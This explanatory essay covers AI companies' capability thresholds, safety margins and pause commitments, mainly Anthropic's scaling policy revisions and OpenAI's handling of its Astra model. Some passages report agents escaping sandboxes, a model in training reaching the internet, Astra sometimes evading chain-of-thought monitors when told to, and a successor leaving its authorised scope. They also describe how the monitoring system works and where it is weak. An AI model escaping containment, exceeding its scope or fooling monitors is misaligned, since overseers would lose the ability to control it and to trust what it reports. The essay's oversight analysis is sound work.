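Painter noted that because the commitment contains no date, people who disagree about when a capability will arrive can all accept it if the safeguard is quick to set up. Karnofsky leaves slower safeguards to the company's own planning. If managers expect the tripwire capability in N years, they should hire enough people to have the safeguards ready by then. A company can make the promise without forecasting when the capability will arrive, but without a forecast it is more likely to face a long delay.

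The developer also has to find out how close a model is to the capability threshold. Ideally, researchers would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without the model, but nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers can use a harmless pathogen instead, but such trials are expensive and slow, so most tests are questions about biology or chemistry, which are easier than making a weapon. A model that does badly on them probably can't replace a weapons expert, but one that does well may be dangerous or may only be good at answering questions.

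### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for systems, such as a chess program, that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but did not yet add much to what people could find elsewhere. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or if it completed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

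Anthropic would need security that made an ASL-3 model's weights hard for criminals to steal, and expensive even for states to steal, before it trained the model. Before Anthropic deployed the model, experts would have to try and fail to get it to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before first training an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test them every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. As a buffer, it aimed to set the warning so that a model that barely triggered it would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

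A model that narrowly stays below the warning level at one test may have four times as much effective compute by the next. Of the sixfold safety margin, a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) would then remain before the threshold. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold growth in a year to illustrate a normal pace of progress. At that rate, the remaining factor of 1.5 would take about ten weeks.

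Ten weeks may be enough to run the tests, but not to build a safeguard that takes six months. Anthropic relied on the pause to provide the extra time. If a model set off the warning before the safeguards were ready, staff had to stop training and check whether it was a false alarm. If the warning was real, they could not resume until the safeguards were in place. A model gets hardly any closer to the threshold while its training is stopped, except through better tools, so staff could take as long as they needed to build the safeguards. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

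The policy allowed for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic thought the ASL-3 requirements might start to constrain it "in the next year or two", and they began to apply 20 months later.

### How large a margin has to be without a pause

A company that cannot or will not pause needs a margin that covers the lead time too. The trigger calculated earlier for the labour ministry's crude payments assumed that someone was watching all the time. A company that tests at intervals may have a model pass the trigger the day after a test and find out only at the next one. If it tests every T months, needs L months to build the safeguards and sees ability double every d months, it has to act once a model reaches

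H ÷ 2^((T + L)/d),

where H is the threshold.

Suppose the company tests every three months and needs six months to put the safeguards in place. Suppose also that ability, measured by time horizon, doubles every four months. Together, the nine months allow 2.25 doublings, a factor of about 4.8, so the company has to act at about a fifth of the threshold. If the threshold is a time horizon of one working month, or 170 hours, the company has to act at about 36 hours, compared with about 60 for the ministry. If ability doubles only every seven months, nine months allow about 1.3 doublings, and the company can wait until about two fifths of the threshold, or 70 hours.

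A company that wrongly assumes the slower rate will have too little time. If ability doubles every four months, it goes from two fifths of the threshold to the threshold in about five months. If the company also misses the trigger by a day, its safeguards will be nearly four months late.

| Months between tests | Months to build safeguards | Trigger if ability doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 7 months |
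|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 35% of the threshold | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | 21% | 41% |
| 6 | 6 | 13% | 30% |
| 3 | 60 | 0.002% | 0.2% |

The last row uses RAND's illustrative figure of five years to reach the highest level of weight security. At the faster rate, the trigger would be a time horizon of 11 seconds, which AI models passed years ago. When a safeguard takes that long to build, the company has to start work based on a forecast or accept a long pause.

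All of these percentages depend on ability growing smoothly and the tests measuring it correctly. A new training method that doubled a model's time horizon overnight would use up four of the nine months, and so would a test that showed only half of what the model could do. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

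Many dangerous capabilities have no numerical scale, so a safety margin for them can't be set as a percentage. One time horizon can be a fifth of another, but nobody knows what a fifth of the ability to help build a biological weapon would be. Anthropic avoided this problem by stating its buffer in effective compute, but it did not know how much more compute would take a model from warning signs to dangerous capability. The same review reported that Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict any buffer with confidence. Anthropic had relied on rough predictions instead, and considered the risk of doing so minimal as long as capabilities kept improving fairly smoothly with scale.

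Version 2.0 of the policy, also from October 2024, dropped the sixfold buffer and instead required Anthropic to make the case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. The policy also extended the three-month testing interval to six months. The latest tests had finished three days late, and Anthropic had found that frequent testing left its teams too little time to improve the tests. By the formula, the longer interval lowers the trigger in the worked example from a fifth of the threshold to an eighth, but Anthropic no longer had a fixed margin to enlarge in response. Fewer, better tests may well be an improvement even so.

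### Acting because nobody could rule the danger out

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, although it had not shown that any model could help a novice build a weapon. According to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), it did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky had joined the company that January, and he wrote the piece as a personal defence of the policy's later rewrite.

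In announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly. These tests could therefore no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

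Anthropic therefore acted on a judgement that it could not rule the danger out, rather than on a percentage as in the formula. The safety margin was the time between a model passing the easy tests and becoming dangerous, and nobody knows whether that was a few months or several years. This approach errs on the side of safety, and it suits safeguards that do little harm if a company switches them on too early. Anthropic says the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost.

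Anthropic could switch on its ASL-3 measures without a pause because it had prepared them in advance. It was already working on them in September 2023, and in October 2024 it published a plan that included *classifiers*, separate AI models that check what users ask and what the main model answers. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have become so good at blocking dangerous requests without something like the policy, since the work needed help from busy people all over the company.

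Anthropic also made the requirements easier to meet. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each safety level before developing models of the level below, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels. In the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, before the deadline was close.

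Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. It defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could pose severe risks, and uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds that a model should reach before those levels. In the 2024 version quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, DeepMind says that if a model reaches an alert threshold before the safeguards are ready, it will pause further deployment or development, or take other steps such as introducing more precise early-warning tests. DeepMind could keep training while it looked for a better test, whereas Anthropic's 2023 policy let staff replace a test that had proved too cautious only after they had stopped training. DeepMind also decided case by case which safeguards each level required, while Anthropic listed them in advance.

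A more precise test is a good response to a false alarm, but models may keep improving while it runs, which reduces the safety margin. If the test takes four months and ability doubles in that time, a developer that starts the test when its models are at half the threshold will get the result as they reach the threshold. Anthropic's experience with the laboratory trial suggests that precise tests of biological risk can take at least four months.

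### Version 3.0: a promise that depends on competitors

Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025)). Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contained that promise. Anthropic committed to maintaining its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. It turned many of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, including security that could withstand leading state-backed groups in their standard operations (RAND's SL4).

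Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0 (2026), acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for.

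In the announcement, Anthropic also says the thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. It had hoped that when a model crossed one, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it was unsure whether its own models had crossed them, which left it with a weak case for persuading others. It also blames a political climate hostile to regulation, and points out that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone.

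Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. By the margin formula, the company should have started long before. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic should have paused to catch up, because he expects a pause by one company to look like a false alarm as long as the evidence is unclear.

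Under that argument, a company need not pause while the evidence is ambiguous, and Karnofsky expects it to stay ambiguous for a long time. He does not rule out one company pausing to sound the alarm, but thinks this would depend on the evidence and politics at the time.

He and Williams and Freund also say that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic made such a judgement about its Claude Opus 4.6 model on February 10. It decided that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was one of its thresholds, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0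 removed the threshold two weeks later, although Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on such risks without waiting for a crossing.

### When Anthropic would still delay

The current policy contains two commitments to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerating AI research.

One applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose it is nine months ahead and the missing safeguard takes two years. It would be free to continue without the safeguard after at most about nine months, whereas the 2023 policy would have required it to pause for the full two years.

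The other commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own argument matches theirs. A single competitor without such an argument releases Anthropic from this commitment. If every company adopted the same clause before any of them had strong safeguards, none would have to delay.

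Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so. Neither statement gives outsiders a condition to check. If a competitor has a better safeguard and the cost is comparable, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily have to delay anything.

| Version | Testing or reporting | Margin below the threshold | If safeguards are not ready |
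|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute and every 3 months | Sixfold, in effective compute | Pause, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Every fourfold increase or 6 months of other improvements | No fixed size | Pause, unless a competitor has gone ahead without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3–6 months | No fixed size | Delay if clearly ahead, or if all close competitors are safe |

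The Risk Reports in the last row cover Anthropic's models, their safeguards and the company's reasons for continuing. If ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 from one report to the next. Anthropic therefore also promises an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. A separate *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as binding. By April it had met one of them by launching research projects on unusually strong security.

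Later versions mostly changed definitions and oversight. Version 3.2 let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of the Risk Reports. Version 3.4, the newest on Anthropic's list in mid-November, specified that the research threshold is not crossed if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays level. Anthropic said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company still has some of its old incentive not to declare the threshold crossed, because doing so can oblige it to delay and brings in an outside reviewer if the public report is heavily redacted.

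### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it had been widening the exceptions. Under the 2023 policy, it would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency. From 2024, it might loosen them if any other leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government for regulation. Williams and Freund conclude that the promise to pause was conditional in principle even before version 3.0.

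Many people had understood the promise to pause as firm. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic promised in bold type to stop scaling up its models, or hold back new ones, if its safety procedures fell behind. The blogger TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recounts that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, cited this sentence to rebuke a critic who doubted that the company had said when it would pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. These private conversations are hard to verify, but Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it.

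TheZvi considers the change a broken promise that people had relied on, including when they decided whether to support the company. He thinks it will make later agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before a dangerous model forced a decision. Habryka calls the old policy obviously unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks the company should never have published it and should be held accountable for doing so.

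Williams and Freund also reacted rather negatively at first, mainly because they thought Anthropic would now be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied the new version, partly because they had never thought a pause was very likely. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used its exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, because a company that relied on the exception would have a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. They still worry that other companies will weaken their frameworks and cite Anthropic as an excuse, without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

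The two sides disagree about how much the withdrawal should lower trust in Anthropic's future promises. Neither argues that Anthropic should have kept the promise simply because it had made it. TheZvi's view that only statements of intent remain is too strong as a description of the text, which still commits Anthropic to delay if it has a clear lead, though Anthropic itself judges whether it does. He has said that he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real cost. Anthropic did delay a training run in November 2026, but the rewritten policy had left that decision to the company.

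Williams and Freund would have liked more commitments that do not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing or spending for the goals in the roadmap. Anthropic could keep such a promise without knowing when a model will cross a threshold, and without stopping work while its rivals continue. Keeping it would also shorten any later pause, because more of the slow work would already be finished.

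## OpenAI's Astra: acting on an observed crossing

Less than six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, OpenAI had to apply a similar rule of its own. In August 2026 it found that a new model, Astra, might have reached a threshold for cyberattacks it had defined sixteen months earlier. OpenAI acted because of what the model did in tests; the rule named no date.

### The threshold and the rule

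OpenAI first published its rules for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023 and rewrote them in April 2025. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model at the *High* threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the *Critical* threshold creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

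In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended, important systems without human help. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only the goal.

If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once the company has written the standard down. Another clause is stricter and requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On August 18, 2026, when OpenAI already suspected that Astra had crossed the threshold, its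 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still promised a revision.

A rule without a date still relies partly on forecasts. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal finding. It also uses forecasts to decide whether to test a model during development instead of just before release. If its forecasts are poor, it may discover a crossing late and have little time to build safeguards.

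### Four weeks from notice to release

The first public sign came in December 2025, when OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably reach High in cybersecurity. GPT-5 had scored 27% on a hacking exercise that August, and a later model scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

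OpenAI tested Astra for several days in early August. On the night of August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls but continued other work on the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

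OpenAI confirmed the crossing on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model at the High level. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in both.

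Two days later, the company began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, but gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber functions.

| Sign | Date | Time until the August 7 notice | Time until the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI expects coming models to be High | December 10, 2025 | 8 months | Nearly 9 months |
| First model treated as High | February 2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
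| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | August 7, 2026 | None | 27 days |
| OpenAI confirms Critical | September 1, 2026 | None | 2 days |

Warning time ends at the crossing, and Astra had probably already gained the capability during training by the time OpenAI tested for it. The 27 days are therefore not warning time in the strict sense. The notice gave the public a few weeks' warning of the release, but it came too late to warn OpenAI of the crossing.

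OpenAI also chose the length of this period. It could have delayed the release by four months if the safeguards had needed that long, though its competitors would have kept working. The 27 days are therefore a measure of how long OpenAI needed to become satisfied with its safeguards, rather than how much time it had available.

Delaying release does not protect against dangers inside the company, such as theft of the weights or a model acting without permission during training. OpenAI needed protection against these from the moment of the crossing, so the most useful warning period was the roughly six months after the first High model. That was long enough to extend monitoring but far too short to build RAND's highest level of weight security. RAND's illustrative figure for building it is five years, so OpenAI would have had to start in 2021.

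### What OpenAI had ready and what it added

OpenAI could move quickly in August partly because it had been adding cyber safeguards since February. It trained its models to refuse harmful requests, used classifiers to detect misuse, and afterwards looked for customers who had abused the models. By the summer it also had a system that monitored a model's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

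| Safeguard | Before August | By Astra's release |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful cyber requests | GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% in a test of attempts to get round its training | Astra refused 91.5% |
| Detecting misuse | Classifiers and later checks for abuse | More context from other conversations, and stricter limits for risky accounts |
| Monitoring reasoning and actions | Mainly internal coding agents and large training runs | All use of Astra with tools, by staff and customers |
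| Isolating research systems | Sandboxes, from which agents escaped in July | Stronger sandboxes and tighter network limits |
| Protecting weights | Controls required at the High standard | Extra protection, including encryption |

Some of the measures in the last column were not responses to the threshold. OpenAI had begun to tighten its sandboxes after the attack on Hugging Face in July. It attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training. A company that began making such changes only after a crossing would have to repeat much of the model's training. The measure most clearly added because of the threshold was the monitoring of all Astra's tool use, which OpenAI required from August 7.

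Under the new monitoring system, automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it covers.

Its main weakness is that it relies partly on the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. Without such instructions it behaved better than its predecessor, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. OpenAI was therefore relying more on the model's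 good behaviour while one of its ways of checking that behaviour became less reliable.

OpenAI acknowledged that the limits on access would also stop some businesses and agencies from using Astra to find flaws in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The company planned to give more defenders access after the first tests, and its *Safety* page lists the announcement of a dedicated model, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5.

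### Which pauses came from the threshold

OpenAI paused work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, and only some of these pauses were related to the Critical threshold. Several involved *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| What OpenAI paused | Cause | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its most capable models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face attack | Gradually, as staff checked each kind of work |
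| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Mainly the Hugging Face attack | After two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet the stricter controls | Critical threshold | Gradually, with much of it still paused on August 18 |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both | August 28 |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on September 20 | October 1 |

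The cause of the two-week pause is not entirely clear. On August 18 OpenAI described it as part of its response to both the attack and the evidence about Astra, but two weeks later it linked the pause to the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, quotes the company as saying its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". She also reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

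If the two weeks were due to the attack, the threshold by itself stopped relatively little. OpenAI also applied the threshold when the attack had already forced the company to interrupt much of its research, so it is hard to know whether it would have acted as readily in a normal month.

OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra, despite the framework's instruction to halt. It could argue that the instruction did not apply in August, because nobody had confirmed the crossing, or in September, because the safeguards were ready by then. By acting on a suspicion, OpenAI took precautions earlier but also avoided the full halt that a confirmed crossing might have required.

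The Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI had not designated as Critical. The company had switched off its production safeguards for a test and later concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the attack. A rule that requires the strongest protection only at the Critical threshold can therefore fail to prevent serious incidents below it, especially during testing.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety, and one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company also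 pointed to its stronger safeguards and the reports it had published.

### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

Anthropic had switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 for much the same reason. It could no longer show that the danger was low. For Astra, 25 days passed between suspicion and confirmation.

Suppose that stricter controls during those 25 days cost 40 million, and that if the model has crossed the threshold, working without them carries a 1% chance of an incident that does 20 billion in damage. The expected damage is then 200 million if the model has crossed. The controls are worth their cost if the chance of a crossing is above

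40 million ÷ 200 million = 20%.

On these invented figures, a company that waited until it was almost certain would act much too late, while one that acted on a 2% chance would spend more than the losses it could expect to prevent. "Cannot rule out" could describe either chance, and OpenAI did not give a probability.

It makes sense to act before the evidence is complete because it is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. The framework treats test results as a lower limit on what people may later get a model to do. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, TheZvi made the same point about the 2023 version. He argued that no team of testers can bring out every ability that internet users will find after a model's release, and he wanted thresholds that allow for this.

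As Anthropic found with its biology tests, the trigger becomes less useful as models improve. Once every new model meets it, the precautions become permanent, and OpenAI would be following a general rule for its most capable models rather than responding to a particular observation.

### Who decides that a model has crossed?

Under the framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's top leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. OpenAI may consult outside experts but does not have to.

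The threshold leaves considerable room for judgement. It requires a model to succeed against "many" hardened critical systems, while *Path to Astra* describes expert tests on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more, unpublished evidence, or may have decided that these tests were enough to justify caution. Outsiders could not easily have shown it was wrong if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

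OpenAI declared the crossing even though this could delay its product. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests OpenAI may have been the first leading AI company to commit to slowing the release of one of its own models over cyber risks. The Trump administration was still developing a process for evaluating models before release, and a White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The delay was fairly short, which probably made the declaration easier. A company facing a pause of several years would have much more reason to interpret "many" strictly.

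The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not invoke this exception in its announcements about Astra.

In September, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, the company announced agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo is allowed to publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information.

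Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators had narrow access and couldn't read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed from its safety staff, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but agreed that the programme fell short of the promise.

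The first evaluations cover the behaviour of models and the safeguards around them during training and internal use. They may show whether OpenAI's monitoring works, but OpenAI still decides whether its next model has crossed a capability threshold.

### After the highest threshold

The framework has no cyber threshold above Critical. If Astra's successors are at least as capable, they will start at the highest level, and further progress in hacking will not trigger anything new.

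The next model was held back for a different reason. Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests measured Astra's tendencies rather than the capabilities that a threshold covers. Astra had done well on similar tests only weeks earlier, so OpenAI could not assume that a successor would behave as well.

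On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before the company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally, each document would be a *safety case*, a full, evidence-backed argument about the risks of going ahead. Nuclear power and aviation use such arguments, but OpenAI conceded that making them equally rigorous for AI would be difficult.

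OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides the safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. Once staff start using a model internally, OpenAI tests its behavior and monitors it closely. After release, OpenAI must also protect against misuse by customers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that the risk rises at the second stage because staff can give the model access to the wider internet, internal messages and code. OpenAI accepts that the safety cases will slow its releases.

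OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A central system called Control Room can stop a task within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, all research on the most advanced models is blocked.

With a trigger, work continues until someone finds evidence of danger. A safety case instead requires staff to show evidence of safety before they continue, so the company doesn't have to guess when a model will cross a threshold, and a missed warning does less harm. But the company still approves its own safety cases, and a team under pressure to release a model may accept a weak one.

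Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed capability thresholds that all AI companies would share. A company would have to prove its safeguards were adequate whenever its models were about to pass one, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI says that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Shared thresholds would reduce that problem, but the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce them.

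OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Unlike the Critical threshold, perplexity is a number that a company can track during training, so it would allow a safety margin. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Someone would also have to find out which score corresponds to which danger.

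## Automated AI research: which capability comes first

OpenAI's rule for Astra dealt with one capability threshold at a time. Other plans depend on which of two thresholds AI crosses first, and for those the order can matter more than either date. Suppose an AI company hopes to use AI agents to work out how to keep its future models safe. It needs agents that do this research reliably before it has agents that can rapidly make models more capable. If the capabilities arrive in that order, the plan can work whether they arrive in 2027 or 2037. If they arrive in the reverse order, a later date helps only by giving people more time to do the safety research themselves.

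Software companies similarly want to use AI to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers can download a model that finds the same flaws. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of AI forecasting. It could help governments predict attacks with biological weapons, but it helps most if it arrives before AI that makes such weapons easier to build.

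### Why the order can be clearer than the dates

The same factors usually affect when two AI thresholds are reached. More investment or a better training method tends to bring both dates forward, and a shortage of chips pushes both back. A forecaster who is five years too early about one will probably be too early about the other, so much of the error cancels out in the estimated gap between them.

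Let s be the standard deviation of each date, which is roughly the typical size of the error, and let ρ be the correlation, which shows how closely the two errors move together. The standard deviation of the gap between the dates is then

s × √(2(1 − ρ)).

If s is six years and ρ is 0.9, the gap between the two dates has a standard deviation of 2.7 years. A forecaster who expects one threshold three years before the other will then be right about the order 87% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation would be 8.5 years, and the forecaster would be right only 64% of the time.

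| Correlation between the errors | Expected gap of 6 months | Expected gap of 1 year | Expected gap of 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 55% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 57% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 65% | 87% |

With a gap of six months, the forecast is little better than a coin toss, even when the errors are highly correlated. The correlation of 0.9 is also an assumption, because nobody can measure it for thresholds that AI has not yet crossed.

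A new method that speeds up the automation of only one kind of research can reverse the expected order. Suppose forecasters expect safety research to be automated three years before capabilities research, and then someone finds a training method that brings automated capabilities research forward by four years without helping to automate safety research. Capabilities research is now expected to be automated a year before safety research, and the chance that safety research comes first is only about 35%.

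Which capability comes first can depend on how forecasters define a vague threshold. "Automated safety research" could mean fixing faults that a test already measures, or judging whether a new model is safe at all. If the first comes before AI greatly speeds up capabilities research and the second comes after, two forecasters could both be right about the order and still disagree, because they are using different definitions.

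Sometimes the definitions of two thresholds nearly determine which will be crossed first. Clymer and colleagues say a company crosses their first threshold for automated research when it would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. At the second, agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people and using less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training. The second is probably harder to reach, and Clymer and colleagues think it may never be crossed. A company that has crossed the first should therefore prepare for the second, but it cannot assume a long gap between them, because both might be crossed at the same time.

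Companies have so far reported reaching or nearing their thresholds in the order biology, cyberattacks, research. Anthropic switched on its safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and declared its Critical threshold crossed in September. In November, Anthropic wrote that it might imminently meet its threshold for accelerating AI research. This order is weak evidence about which abilities AI gains first, because each company decides how high to set its thresholds. A company that sets a low bar for biology and a high bar for research will probably report biology first, whatever its models are good at. Anthropic also switched on its biology safeguards only as a precaution.

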